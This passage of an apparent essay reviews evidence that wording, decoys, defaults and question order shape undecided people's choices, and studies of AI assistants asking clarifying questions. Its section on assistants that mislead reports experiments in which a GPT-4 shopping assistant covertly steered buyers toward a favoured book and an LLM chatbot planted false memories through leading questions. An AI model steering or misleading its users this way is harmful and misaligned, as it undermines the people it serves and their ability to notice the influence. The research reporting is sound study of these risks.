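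The meta-analysis *Where are the context effects?* pooled 29,538 observations from 23 papers. It found robust effects on relative shares for both compromises and decoys, but only weak effects on absolute shares.

A decoy is an option that is clearly worse than one of the others, the target, but not clearly worse than the target's competitor. A hotel ten minutes' walk from the venue at $320 would be a decoy for the near hotel, which is closer and cheaper. It is not clearly worse than the $190 hotel, because it is closer to the venue. Huber, Payne and Puto reported in 1982 that adding a decoy makes the target more popular, which researchers call the attraction effect. Hardly anyone should choose the decoy, and by the usual standards of rational choice, adding it should not make the target more popular.

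One proposed mechanism is that the decoy makes the target's trade-off look good by comparison. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, illustrate this with cars. Suppose a car that does 35 miles per gallon costs $10,000 more than one that does 25, or $1,000 for each extra mile per gallon. If a third car does 36 miles per gallon and costs $7,000 more than the second, $1,000 per extra mile per gallon seems a bargain. A decoy can also widen the range of values under consideration, so that the target's weak point seems less serious.

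Both explanations rely on people comparing numbers, and Frederick and colleagues suspected that the effect did too. Across 38 studies, they gave some people a choice of two options and others the same two plus a decoy. Some participants read numerical descriptions, while others saw, tasted or touched what they were choosing. These are some of the results:

| Choice | How people learned about the options | Target's share without decoy | Target's share with decoy |
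|---|---|---|---|
| Two bets | Chance of winning as a percentage | 14% | 28% |
| The same bets | Chance of winning as a shaded part of a wheel | 24% | 26% |
| Two televisions | Picture quality as a rating | 33% | 57% |
| The same televisions | Picture quality as a photograph | 53% | 35% |
| Two hotel rooms | Decor as a photograph | 70% | 67% |

The decoy worked in four of the five cases where people had only numbers, two of the five where they also had a picture or a verbal description, and none of the 27 where they experienced at least one feature directly. It seemed to backfire with photographs of televisions, but this did not happen again in a larger study of about 4,000 web users.

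An experiment with films gave an equally clear null result. In a doctoral thesis, *Essays on context effects in behavioural economics*, Trendl (2019) had people rate 200 films, then used each person's ratings to build the choices they were offered. The target and the competitor had equal ratings, while the decoy resembled the target but was rated at least three points lower on a seven-point scale. The 101 participants in the analysis chose the target 50% of the time, exactly the rate expected if the decoy had no effect.

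Defenders of the attraction effect reply that such tests often lack a proper decoy. According to *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* (2025), the effect requires that people can see that the decoy is worse than the target but have more difficulty seeing that it is worse than the competitor. In one of the paper's experiments, star-like shapes designed to meet this condition produced the effect, while rectangles in the same triangular layout produced no overall effect. Castillo (2017), in *The attraction effect and its explanations*, also found the effect in choices between bets, though it was smaller than earlier work had suggested.

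The decoy effect seems to be smaller still outside the laboratory. Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, analysed 3.6 million wine purchases from a British grocery chain. They looked at pairs of popular wines, one cheaper and the other rated higher by users of a wine app. They inferred which other wines were available from what people bought in the same shop that day. When one wine in a pair was both cheaper and better rated than the average of the other wines, shoppers were roughly one percentage point more likely to choose it. The study did not randomly assign shoppers to different selections of wine, so it is weaker evidence of cause than an experiment.

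The failures with photographs and films may not carry over to clarifying questions. An assistant that lists three hotels by nightly rate and minutes to the venue comes close to the numerical descriptions that produced the effect, while a booking site full of photographs is closer to the descriptions that did not. The assistant can also include a decoy without any dishonest purpose, since a search for hotels near the venue will often turn up one that is slightly worse than another. The more expensive hotel may benefit more from such a decoy. In their meta-analysis, *Asymmetric Decoy Effects on Lower-Quality Versus Higher-Quality Brands*, Heath and Chatterjee (1995) found that decoys took more customers from lower-quality competitors than from higher-quality ones.

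### The order of reasons and questions

Weber and Johnson's account of people querying their own memory, in which the reasons recalled first suppress later ones, is known as query theory. Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan developed it in *Aspects of Endowment* (2007) to explain why people ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it. Owners, they proposed, first think of reasons to keep the object, while buyers first think of reasons to keep their money. They had participants list their thoughts while setting a price, and scored the order of the thoughts as

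2 × (median position of the thoughts against the object − median position of the thoughts in its favour) / number of thoughts

The score is 1 if all the favourable thoughts come first and −1 if they all come last. Sellers averaged 0.62 and buyers 0.26. Johnson and colleagues then told people to reverse their natural order, so that sellers, for example, listed the drawbacks first. The gap between selling and buying prices shrank or disappeared. This is stronger evidence that the order of thoughts affects the price than the scores alone, which could also arise if people settled on a price first and then produced reasons to match.

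A single word can change the order in which people think of a choice's advantages and drawbacks. In *A Dirty Word or a Dirty World?* (2010), David Hardisty, Johnson and Weber offered people products such as airline tickets, with a surcharge to cover the cost of carbon emissions. Calling the surcharge a tax rather than an offset made Republicans and independents less willing to choose the ticket that included it, and they tended to think of its drawbacks earlier. Democrats responded in much the same way to both labels.

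For the hotel booking, the assistant could ask, "What would you like about being across the street from the venue, and is there anything against it?", or it could ask for the objections first. Both versions ask for the same reasons and look more neutral than a question that mentions only walking or only savings. Query theory predicts that asking for the advantages first will lead more people to choose the near hotel. Much of the supporting evidence comes from Johnson, Weber and their collaborators, so independent researchers have tested this prediction less than the disease problem.

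An earlier question can also affect the answer to a later one. In one study of bets by Frederick and colleagues, half the participants estimated the chances of winning before they chose a bet, and half afterwards. Of those who estimated first, 71% took the safer bet, compared with 62% of those who chose first. The researchers were not looking for this difference, so it needs confirmation. If it holds up, asking "How long a journey to the venue would you accept?" before offering the two hotels could make distance matter more in the choice.

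Dividing one decision into several questions can also lead people to choose a combination they would reject if they saw the total. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to look at two choices before making either. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people (73%) chose the sure gain and the risky loss, which together amount to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the risky gain and the sure loss, which amount to a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, a better result in every case. When another 86 people saw the two totals side by side, all of them chose the better one.

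An assistant that plans a whole trip through separate questions could lead its principal into a similar mistake. Suppose the conference lasts three days and three nights. When the assistant asks about hotels, the principal chooses to pay $360 extra in total to avoid 150 minutes on trams. When it asks about flights, they decline to pay $90 extra for a direct flight that would save three hours. Each answer is reasonable on its own, but choosing the cheaper hotel and the direct flight would have saved more time for $270 less.

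### Defaults and recommendations

A default is the option a person gets if they do nothing. An assistant can add a default to an open question by writing, "I've picked the hotel across the street at $310. I'll book it unless you'd like the one at $190." If it instead marks one of two buttons "recommended", the person still has to choose, but knows which option the assistant expects to be right.

In an online experiment for *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people to imagine that they had moved to a new state and had to decide whether to be organ donors. When the default was not to donate, 42% chose to become donors, and when it was to donate, 82% remained donors. Among people who had to choose without a default, 79% agreed to donate. Switching from the default took a click, so effort can explain little of the difference.

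Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues, in *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (2019), pooled 58 studies of defaults and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations. If half of people would choose an option anyway, an effect that size would raise the share to about 77% when the option is the default. The effects varied widely. Defaults had more influence when people took them as recommendations, or felt as if they already had the default option and would be giving it up. People are likely to take an assistant's suggestion as a recommendation, since they use assistants partly for their judgment.

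Researchers dispute the size of the average effect because of publication bias. Studies that find an effect are more likely to be published, so an average of published studies can be too high. The dispute centres on nudges, which include defaults and other techniques that influence choices without removing options or changing prices much. Stephanie Mertens and colleagues, in *The Effectiveness of Nudging* (2022), pooled more than 200 studies and reported an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, with larger effects for techniques such as defaults that change how a choice is structured. They noted signs of publication bias but considered the overall finding sound.

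Maximilian Maier and colleagues replied the same year in *No Evidence for Nudging after Adjusting for Publication Bias*. They corrected for the number of weak results they estimated had gone unpublished and got an average effect of 0.04. On the same scale as before, an effect of the first average size would raise an option's share from 50% to about 69%, and one of the corrected size would raise it to about 52%. For techniques that change the structure of a choice, however, they found the evidence inconclusive rather than against an effect. Barnabas Szaszi and colleagues objected to relying on any single average, because the effects differ so much between techniques and settings.

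So the dispute casts more doubt on whether nudges work in general than on whether defaults sometimes work. But it does mean that 77% is probably too high a forecast for an ordinary booking question.

A recommendation can also change someone's answer for a good reason. If the assistant has read the reviews and knows that the cheap hotel is noisy, "recommended" gives the principal useful information, and an informed principal might well follow the recommendation. Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie made a similar argument about wording in 2006. A speaker who calls a glass half empty rather than half full usually has a reason, such as that the glass was full before, and listeners can reasonably infer this. A question's form may therefore influence people partly because they treat it as evidence. In that case, an assistant that chooses its wording or default arbitrarily misinforms its principal, even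 if every word is true.

### The effect of being asked

People who answer a question about what they will do sometimes become more likely to do it, which psychologists call the question-behaviour effect. Weber and Johnson's example of people who bought computers after a question about their intentions is one case. In a study reported in 1980, Steven Sherman telephoned people and asked them to predict whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for a cancer charity, and nearly half said they would. When a different caller asked them to volunteer a few days later, 31% agreed, compared with 4% of people who had received no earlier call.

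One possible explanation is that the question brings an existing attitude to mind, which gives the attitude more influence later. Another is that people may feel uncomfortable acting against their own prediction. If so, an answer would work as a small commitment, even when the person had not thought about the matter until asked.

Typical effects are far smaller than Sherman's. Chantelle Wood and colleagues pooled 116 tests in 2016 and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations. In 2015, Angela Rodrigues and colleagues pooled randomized trials on health behaviour and found an average of only 0.09, and they warned that bias in the studies might account for some of it. If half of people would act anyway, effects of these sizes would raise the share who act to about 61% and 54%. In a well-known 1987 experiment, people voted more often after predicting that they would, but a larger study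 in 2003 failed to replicate the result.

Before booking the hotel, the assistant might ask, "Will you be having breakfast at the hotel?" A principal who had not thought about breakfast may say yes because it sounds sensible. The assistant then drops every hotel without a restaurant, and the principal may eat hotel breakfasts they would otherwise have skipped. The question has added a requirement that was not in the instruction, even though it does not favour either answer.

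### What makes people less susceptible

Knowing a subject well seems to do little to stop gain and loss wording from changing people's choices. Tversky and Kahneman saw the reversal in the disease problem among physicians and university teachers. Gaines cites Kahneman's later recollection that Tversky had also found it among public-health officials, who responded with "embarrassed silence" when told they had been inconsistent. These officials knew about disease control, but probably few had made that particular choice before.

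Experience with the choice may help more. In the wine data, regular buyers showed little or no decoy effect, and most of the effect came from shoppers who bought wine less often. Devine and colleagues suggest that regular buyers rely on habit or on their memory of particular bottles. They also note that an app's ratings may be a poor measure of quality for people who have tasted the wines. The decoy could then seem ineffective for regular buyers only because it was not worse to them.

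A question also has less influence on someone who already has a strong preference. The principal with the bad knee, for example, will ask for the near hotel in response to almost any wording. In a 2014 reply to critics, Huber, Payne and Puto listed strong existing preferences first among the conditions that weaken the attraction effect, and the Democrats in the airline-ticket experiment may be an example. The equation from Kahneman and colleagues predicts this, because in it a large difference in underlying valuation outweighs a small influence from the form of the response.

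High stakes are a less dependable safeguard. Tversky and Kahneman report that people still picked the worse combination of gambles when they played for real money. Gaines expected a real pandemic to make people think harder about the disease problem, and the small overall effect he found seemed to support this. But among respondents who knew someone who had died of COVID, the gap between the two wordings was about 20 percentage points, compared with about 6 among the others. This is the opposite of what he expected, though the group was too small for a firm conclusion. His respondents were also not making real decisions about anyone's life, and researchers can rarely randomize wording where a wrong answer would do serious harm.

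### How much support this gives Premise 2

Premise 2 claims only that the form of a question partly determines how undecided people answer, and the evidence is good enough to accept it. The strongest evidence is for gain and loss wording, an effect that dozens of teams have reproduced at somewhat more than half its original size. Adding a third option also seems to reliably change the relative shares of the first two when people compare options by numbers. Defaults very likely influence some choices, but the size of their effect remains uncertain. The evidence for query theory is promising but comes from fewer independent teams. The effects of decoys in realistic displays and the question-behaviour effect are too weak or too unreliable to support the premise.

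None of these effects lets a questioner get any answer it likes. Even in the original disease problem, 28% of students rejected the certain programme when the wording favoured it, and 22% accepted it when the wording did not. The effects also matter less when the principal has made the choice before, so the premise is limited to much the same cases as Premise 1, which are unfamiliar choices with reasons on each side.

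Most of the evidence comes from written surveys with fixed questions. Someone talking with an assistant can ask for missing information, request another option or reject the question, which could weaken the effects. But many people will answer an assistant's quick question with no more thought than they would give a survey, and they may trust the assistant's suggestions more. The experiments also usually vary one feature at a time, whereas a single message from an assistant combines wording, a list of options, an order and often a recommendation. These influences could add up or cancel out, and we can't tell which from studies of each feature alone.

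## What studies of AI systems asking questions have found

Unlike a survey, an assistant responds to each answer, which might strengthen the effects of wording, options and order. Experiments with AI systems only partly show whether this happens, because researchers designed most of them to test whether asking questions makes an assistant more useful, which it usually does.

### Gains from asking

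In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) compared how well people convey their preferences to an AI system by writing a prompt and by making choices. Choices worked better, and as few as two had the same predictive value as a prompt. Ellis and Huang attribute most of the difference to the difficulty of turning preferences into prompts. The difference was largest among people who showed more "Allais-type" behaviour, a common inconsistency in choices under risk. For example, someone may prefer a sure prize to a larger one that is only likely, but prefer the larger prize when the chances of winning either are reduced by the same proportion. Participants also misjudged the two methods and often chose the less accurate one. A principal who tells the assistant how they want to be asked may therefore choose the less accurate method too.

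Telling a language model to ask questions does not make it ask good ones. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models with such a prompt either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Their training method, CIGAsk, therefore rewards a model separately for how it asks and when it asks. The reward for how it asks is

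log P(correct answer | conversation with the user's reply) − log P(correct answer | conversation without it)

A second model, which stays the same throughout training, supplies the probabilities. If the reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 20% to 80%, the reward is log 4, or about 1.4. A reply that leaves the probability unchanged earns 0. The reward for deciding when to ask depends on whether the request is labelled ambiguous or clear. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents that use software tools. The agent should ask only when it expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the user's goal and help it use the tools. According to the paper, models without this kind of reward tend to ask safe, generic questions.

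Tests with people also favour training over prompting. *CollabLLM* (2025) randomly assigned 201 people, who had only a rough idea of their task, to one of three assistants: an ordinary model, the same model prompted to be proactive, or one trained to collaborate. The trained model did best on several measures. The prompted one often asked unnecessary questions, and one participant complained that it asked "the same questions over and over".

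*Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) describes four studies of chatbots that ask about a person's circumstances. In the largest, 130 Americans put their own health questions to two assistants in random order. One assistant asked a clarifying question in 88% of its first replies and the other in 8%. Participants preferred the one that asked more often on helpfulness, relevance of questions, understanding of their goals and tailoring of the conversation to them. They had no clear preference on ease of use, efficiency or which assistant they would use next time. In an earlier study, only one of ten participants directly answered the assistant's clarifying questions, partly because the questions appeared at inconsistent places in long replies, and one participant took them for "rhetorical questions".

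A typical question in the largest study was whether the person had recently had an infection, surgery or an injury. Such a question already has an answer before anyone asks it. The health studies are therefore good evidence that asking helps when people have left out a fact, but weaker evidence about people who have not made up their minds.

Zou, Sun and colleagues found in *Asking Clarifying Questions* that poor questions lowered both people's satisfaction and their search performance. They gave 89 people web searches to carry out, such as finding out about the city of Bellevue in Washington State. A good question asked which Bellevue they meant, while a poor one asked what they wanted to know about Bellevue Hospital in New York. A good question after a poor one made up for some of the harm, but people explored the search results less after a good question if they had seen a poor one first.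 The searchers knew which Bellevue they wanted, so the questions affected how they searched without changing their goal.

### Scoring a question when the goal may move

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) is an early and influential study of language models as questioners. GPT-4 questioned people for five minutes about which articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a computer program should accept as valid. It asked yes-or-no questions in one version, asked open questions in another, and invented borderline cases for the person to judge in a third. The study had 388 participants, some of whom instead wrote a description of their preferences or labelled existing examples.

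Participants then judged a set of new cases, and GPT-4 predicted their judgments from what they had told it. Its score was the probability it gave to the person's actual answer, so if it put the probability of "yes" at 0.8 and the person said no, it scored 0.2. GPT-4's questions often produced better predictions than written descriptions or labelled examples did, and participants reported that answering them took less effort. They also said the questions had raised considerations they had not foreseen.

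The reporting view is that the questions reminded people of things they already cared about, while the construction view is that they gave people new things to care about. The scores fit either view, because participants judged the test cases only after the questioning. Suppose GPT-4 asks whether it matters that the baker is poor, and a participant who has never thought about this says yes. If the participant then takes the baker's poverty into account in the test cases, GPT-4 will predict their judgments well whether the question uncovered a moral view or created one. Comparing participants with people who judged the same cases without being questioned would help to separate the two explanations.

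Other research uses setups in which questions cannot shape the user's preferences. Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, trained a model to ask about people's taste in films. They took a written profile of each user and removed it piece by piece, starting with the most specific details, then trained the model to ask for the missing pieces in the opposite order. The model learned to ask about genres before directors. To test it, they had a second language model play the user by looking up each answer in the full profile and replying "I don't know" if the profile didn't contain one. A question about war films therefore cannot lead this simulated user to develop a taste for them. CIGAsk has a similar limitation, since its reward requires a correct answer fixed before the conversation.

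### Helping people find out what they want

Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, criticise this reliance on users who can answer anything. Someone buying their first hiking boots may not know that the depth of the sole's tread matters, so asking how deep they want it is little help. If users know all their preferences, an assistant does best by asking them many questions at the start. Saracay and colleagues observed similar behaviour in GPT-5.2, which asked a median of nine questions.

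Their model of a less expert user, CoPref, starts from the set of all features F that might matter in a choice. At turn t of the conversation, the user has formed preferences about only some of them, S_t ⊆ F. An expert user has S_t = F throughout, while a CoPref user starts with a small set that grows as the assistant does the right things. What the assistant has to do depends on the feature:

| Kind of feature | What lets the user form a preference | Examples from clothing |
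|---|---|---|
| Search | A clarifying question | Colour, type of garment |
| Experience | Seeing actual options | Detachable hood, printed slogan |
| Credence | A technical explanation | Woven fabric, toxin-free certification |

Options and explanations can also bring out preferences about search features. For a hotel, price is probably a search feature and the feel of the room an experience feature. The cancellation policy might be a credence feature for someone who has never had to cancel.

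Saracay and colleagues checked the model with 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, participants could answer a question directly, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Nobody answered all ten questions directly, and 44% used all three kinds of response. Participants went on to state a preference 85% of the time after examples and 75% of the time after explanations. Gender was the only feature that fell into the same category for everyone.

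This is some of the most direct evidence for Premise 1 in conversations with an assistant, since every participant was asked at least one ordinary question they were not ready to answer. But the group was small, and the study covered only one imagined purchase. Saracay and colleagues also counted any written preference as a success and did not test whether the mix of options shown affected it. Someone who sees three high-necked sweaters and one V-neck may state a different preference from someone who sees three V-necks and one high-necked sweater.

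They then built CoShop, a benchmark in which AI agents help simulated users find clothes, films or books. It has 100 users for each type of product, based on records of real people's purchases and ratings. An agent can talk with the user for up to five turns before it searches the catalogue and recommends five items. The user picks one, judging only by the features they have formed preferences about. The agent and user succeed if this is the user's target item. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3% of the time when it had the user's full preferences from the beginning, but only 27.6% of the time with CoPref users. None of the five models tested exceeded 56% for any of the three types of product.

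Sometimes the agent's report left out or misdescribed important features, and often the user had learned too little to recognise the right item. These were bigger difficulties than finding the items. Newer models may do better, but the results show that a system can be good at following complete instructions and still be poor at helping someone work out what those instructions should be.

CoPref only partly adopts the construction view, because each user has a target item, x*, from the beginning. Any preference a user forms about a feature is for the value that x* has. The assistant's examples can speed up or delay the formation of that preference but can't change it. These users resemble the people in Plott's and Simonson's accounts, who need experience to discover the preferences they already have. Saracay and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences may be less stable, and that one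 example or explanation may not be enough to form them. Their scoring depends on the target, because without one there would be no correct item for the user to pick. A high score on CoShop would therefore show that an assistant teaches its users well, but not that it avoids influencing their tastes.

### How carefully people check what they get

Even if a question leads someone to a poor answer, they may notice when they see the result. The experiment by Zheng and colleagues tested how carefully people check the result. Each of the 180 participants imagined making three everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock or renting an apartment in Chicago. Every decision had three parts, each combining a firm requirement with a preference that the written brief left open. For example, the lock had to be installed within a week, but the brief did not say whether participants would install it themselves.

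Half the participants received the assistant's recommendation straight away. The other half first answered two clarifying questions, each with two options that spelled out a benefit and a drawback, and the recommendation followed their answers. For participants who were not asked, the recommendation followed one of the two options at random. Each participant saw three recommendations, two of which broke one of the stated requirements. For instance, the assistant might recommend a lock that someone could install themselves, as they wanted, but that would take two weeks to arrive. Participants could catch this by comparing the recommendation with the brief, which stayed on the screen.

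| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted unchanged, all recommendations | 46% | 60% |
| Accepted unchanged, correct recommendations | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted unchanged, recommendations with an error | 39% | 52% |
| Average time spent reading the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Asked for a change to suit a personal preference | 19% | 11% |

People who had answered questions accepted 60% of recommendations with an error in a part the assistant had asked about, and 43% of those with an error elsewhere. The group that answered no questions accepted 39%, so most of the extra acceptance concerned topics the assistant had asked about. People also pointed out fewer of the errors on those topics, 23% compared with 37%.

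The people who answered questions felt that the assistant understood their requirements better and felt less need to double-check its work, but they did not trust it more in general. Zheng and colleagues suggest that when people answer a question and see their answer reflected in the recommendation, they feel that part of the task is settled.

But these participants also received better recommendations. The assistant had to guess all the preferences of the people it did not question, so those people had more reason to ask for changes. The same applies to the comparison between topics, because the assistant guessed only on the topic it had not asked about. Zheng and colleagues say that their design cannot separate the two explanations. Adding a group who stated the same preferences in their opening request, without being asked, could help separate them. The evidence on whether people overlooked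 more errors is weaker than the evidence on acceptance. Those who had answered questions identified the error in 30% of the faulty recommendations, compared with 38% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

The experiment measures how closely people examine a result and does not show that questions changed anyone's preferences. Participants who accepted the late delivery still had a brief that called for installation within a week. Everyone who received a given question saw the same wording and options, and nobody recorded what participants preferred beforehand. The results therefore do not bear on Premise 2, but they do bear on Premise 4, which depends on whether an answer given in passing becomes the intention the assistant serves. Suppose a principal asks for free cancellation, and the assistant asks only whether they would rather be near the venue or save money.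 If it then books the near hotel at a non-refundable rate, the principal may see "across the street from the venue", recognise their own answer, and read no further. For the same reason, they may not consider whether they really wanted the near hotel, though Zheng and colleagues did not test this. Their participants had nothing of their own at stake, and people might look harder at a booking they had to pay for.

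### Framed choices in conversation

Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, varied how a chatbot posed a choice in preregistered experiments with 1,648 participants. The chatbot first asked each person about their preferences on an unrelated subject, such as music. Some people got easy yes-or-no questions, such as whether they liked pop. Others got harder questions that asked them to compare artists whose fees and ratings were described only relative to one another, and they also had to memorise some of the details. The chatbot then posed one of six choices adapted from earlier research, with the wording or the existing option varied at random.

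Pilli and Nallur report the results as Cohen's h, a measure of the difference between two proportions. The table shows these values converted to percentage points, assuming the two groups' shares are equally far from 50%, one above and one below.

| What varied | Gap after easy questions | Gap after demanding questions |
|---|---|---|
| Risky choice between two plans, described in different ways | 10 | 36 |
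| Public transport or car, with or without a mention of sustainability | 11 | 28 |
| Distance to a restaurant, in miles or minutes | 14 | 7 |
| Which budget allocation was already in place | 38 | 39 |
| Which college the person already worked at | 23 | 28 |
| Which investment the person already held | 4 | 2 |

The first two wording effects were large enough to rule out chance after demanding questions, but none of the three was after easy ones. The existing option had a clear influence in the budget and college problems regardless of how hard the earlier questions were, but no clear influence on investments.

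These effects evidently persist in conversation. Existing options still strongly influenced choices, and the first two of the three wording effects grew when the chatbot had already made people think hard. An assistant that asks a series of detailed questions before the important one may therefore make the principal more susceptible to its wording. When planning a conference trip, for example, it might ask about airlines, baggage, connections and arrival times before the choice of hotel. But the demanding conversation was probably harder than most bookings. The choices were also hypothetical, and the chatbot presented them without any instruction from the participant. Pilli and Nallur also asked language models to predict what each participant would choose. The predictions varied in accuracy but reproduced the same biases, including the stronger effects after a demanding conversation.

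### Assistants that advise, reflect and mislead

Researchers have also tested an assistant instructed to influence people. Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, gave 528 people in Britain up to ten minutes to chat with a shopping assistant based on GPT-4. The participants then chose which of two Haruki Murakami novels they would want to buy. The assistant had instructions to favour one novel subtly, without lying. About 36% of participants would have chosen the other book if the assistant had favoured it. Participants knew that the assistant served a seller who preferred to sell some books over others, but 39% did not recognise the attempt to influence them, and the assistant also swayed those who did recognise it.

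The assistant did more than ask questions. Werner and colleagues had three language models rate the conversations, and a majority judged that the assistant had asked about the person's preferences in 83% of them and had used persuasion in 98%. It also mentioned the favoured book far more often than the other. The experiment therefore shows that an assistant can steer people in conversation, but not how much it could steer them by asking questions. The researchers also deliberately picked two similar books that few participants were likely to have strong feelings about, which should make steering easier.

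Leading questions from a chatbot can change what people remember. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) reports an experiment with simulated witness interviews about a robbery, in which some questions assumed things that had not happened. When people answered the misleading questions in a survey, 21.6% of responses showed a false memory. The rate was 26.8% with a chatbot that followed a script and 36.4% with one that replied freely using a language model. The language-model chatbot could reinforce a mistaken answer, and it kept suggesting a false detail, such as a robber's tattoo, even when the person was unsure. A week later, the rate was 36.8% for this chatbot and 29.2% for the survey.

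The higher rate for the chatbot that replied freely suggests that a conversation can add to the effect of a question's wording. A false memory differs from a new preference because a recording of the robbery could prove the memory wrong, while no comparable record exists for an undecided principal's choice of hotel. But if Weber and Johnson are right that people build preferences from memory, a question that distorts a memory could also affect preferences. For example, an assistant that asks "Since you disliked the tram last time, would you rather walk?" when the principal never complained about the tram might distort the principal's memory of the trip and also affect their preference.

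In *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a research company that studies how people make decisions, compares assistants that give advice with one that asks open questions. The trial gave 3,793 participants in Britain and the United States a series of decisions designed to produce familiar biases. The first group had no assistant, the second could choose to consult one, and the third had to send the assistant at least one message before answering. The fourth had to consult a "reflective" assistant, whose instructions were to ask questions such as "What are we assuming is true here from the start?" instead of giving answers.

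Compulsory advice reduced three of the biases. In one problem, participants had booked a hotel conference room when a better one became available for free. Those who had paid $300 were more likely to keep the booking than those who had paid $30, by 29 percentage points without an assistant and 16 points with advice. But advice made the decoy effect worse. When BIT added an inferior magazine subscription to a list of two, the share choosing the cheapest one fell by about 10 points without an assistant and about 30 points with advice. The assistant often recognised the decoy as a trick, then recommended the option the decoy was meant to promote.

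The reflective assistant did not clearly reduce any of these biases. Its one clear effect was on a pair of moral problems about a runaway train. Most people think it acceptable to switch the train to a track where it will kill one person instead of five, but not to push a man in front of it to save the five. The gap in approval was about 71 percentage points without an assistant, and about 14 points smaller with the reflective one. BIT thinks the questions made people consider what the two cases have in common. If so, the questions changed the moral judgments people gave without proposing an answer. BIT points out that there are philosophical reasons to treat the two cases differently, so it is debatable whether those judgments were better.

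All of BIT's comparisons are uncertain because many people dropped out. Of those who started without an assistant, 94% finished, compared with 65% of those who started with the reflective assistant. BIT calculates that some of the effects could be much smaller or reversed if the people who left differed as much as possible from those who stayed.

### The experiment that is missing

The most direct test of Premise 2 for assistants would randomly vary the wording or options of a clarifying question about people's own instructions, then measure what they intended. A search of preprints posted since June 2025 found no such experiment, although an older one, or one published elsewhere, may exist. The closest preprint, *If we misunderstand the client, we misspend 100 hours* (2025), compares multiple-choice with free-text answers to an AI system's questions. The multiple-choice answers were clearer,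 but the researchers measured the quality of the answers, not whether the format had changed what people wanted. A list of options might produce clear answers because people don't have to work out their own. Pilli and Nallur did vary the wording and record people's choices, but their chatbot was not clarifying anything that participants had asked for.

The experiment would need more people than most studies of assistants have had. If half of principals choose the near hotel under one wording, researchers would need about 390 people per wording to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference under another, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a five-point difference would take almost 1,600 per wording. With 90 people in each group, as in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, researchers could reliably detect only a difference of about 21 points or more in a single choice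 between two hotels. Principals with settled preferences would also reduce the overall difference. If a third were undecided and the wording moved their answers by 30 points, the overall difference would be ten points. A company whose assistant already displays multiple-choice questions could easily collect enough answers by varying the order of the options and recording which bookings people keep.

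## Whether an answer removes the incoherence

In Herd's proposal, the assistant asks about a confused trade-off and leaves the principal to sort it out. But people can answer such a question without resolving their confusion. The assistant learns from the answer which hotel to book, but whether the answer also changes the principal's underlying wishes depends on why the instruction left the choice open.

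### What an answer does in four conditions

A principal who forgot to mention a detail already ranks the hotels. The one with the bad knee, for example, prefers the near hotel and says so when asked. The assistant learns this from the answer, but the principal's preferences stay the same.

A principal with incomplete preferences has no ranking of the two hotels to report. If they merely liked the hotels equally, a $5 discount on the cheap one would make them prefer it, but if they have never worked out how to weigh money against time on a tram, the discount leaves them as undecided as before. Their answer can fill part of this gap without contradicting anything, by setting a lower limit on what being near is worth to them. If they choose the near hotel at $120 more a night and stand by that choice, they should also choose it at $80 more, but they may still have no idea what they would do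 at $160 more.

When a principal's preferences run in a circle, each of their answers about a pair of hotels may be sincere and stable. But they will prefer another hotel to whichever one in the circle the assistant books. The circle remains until they give up one of the rankings that form it, and a question about a single pair doesn't make them do so.

When a principal's preference reverses depending on how the options are described, their answer to a clarifying question shows what they prefer under one description. They would still give the opposite answer if the question used the other description.

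| Condition | Effect of the answer on this booking | Likely result of asking again next month in other words |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten detail | Reports a ranking that already existed | The same answer |
| Incomplete preferences | Picks between options the person had not ranked | Either answer |
| Preferences in a circle | Settles one pair | The same answer for that pair, and a conflict once other pairs come up |
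| Preferences that reverse with the frame | Reports the preference under one description | Possibly the opposite answer |

The last column assumes that the principal has forgotten the first answer. If they remember it, they may repeat it to be consistent, and a researcher could then no longer tell the conditions apart by asking again.

### Consistent answers after an arbitrary start

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003) how orderly such answers can look. They asked 55 business students whether they would buy each of six products for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, which is unrelated to the products. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing that either answer might lead to a real purchase. Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered two to three and a half times as much as those in the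 bottom fifth.

| Product | Average offer, lowest fifth of numbers | Average offer, highest fifth of numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 |

Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one. They seemed to know which product in each pair was worth more, but not how much either was worth.

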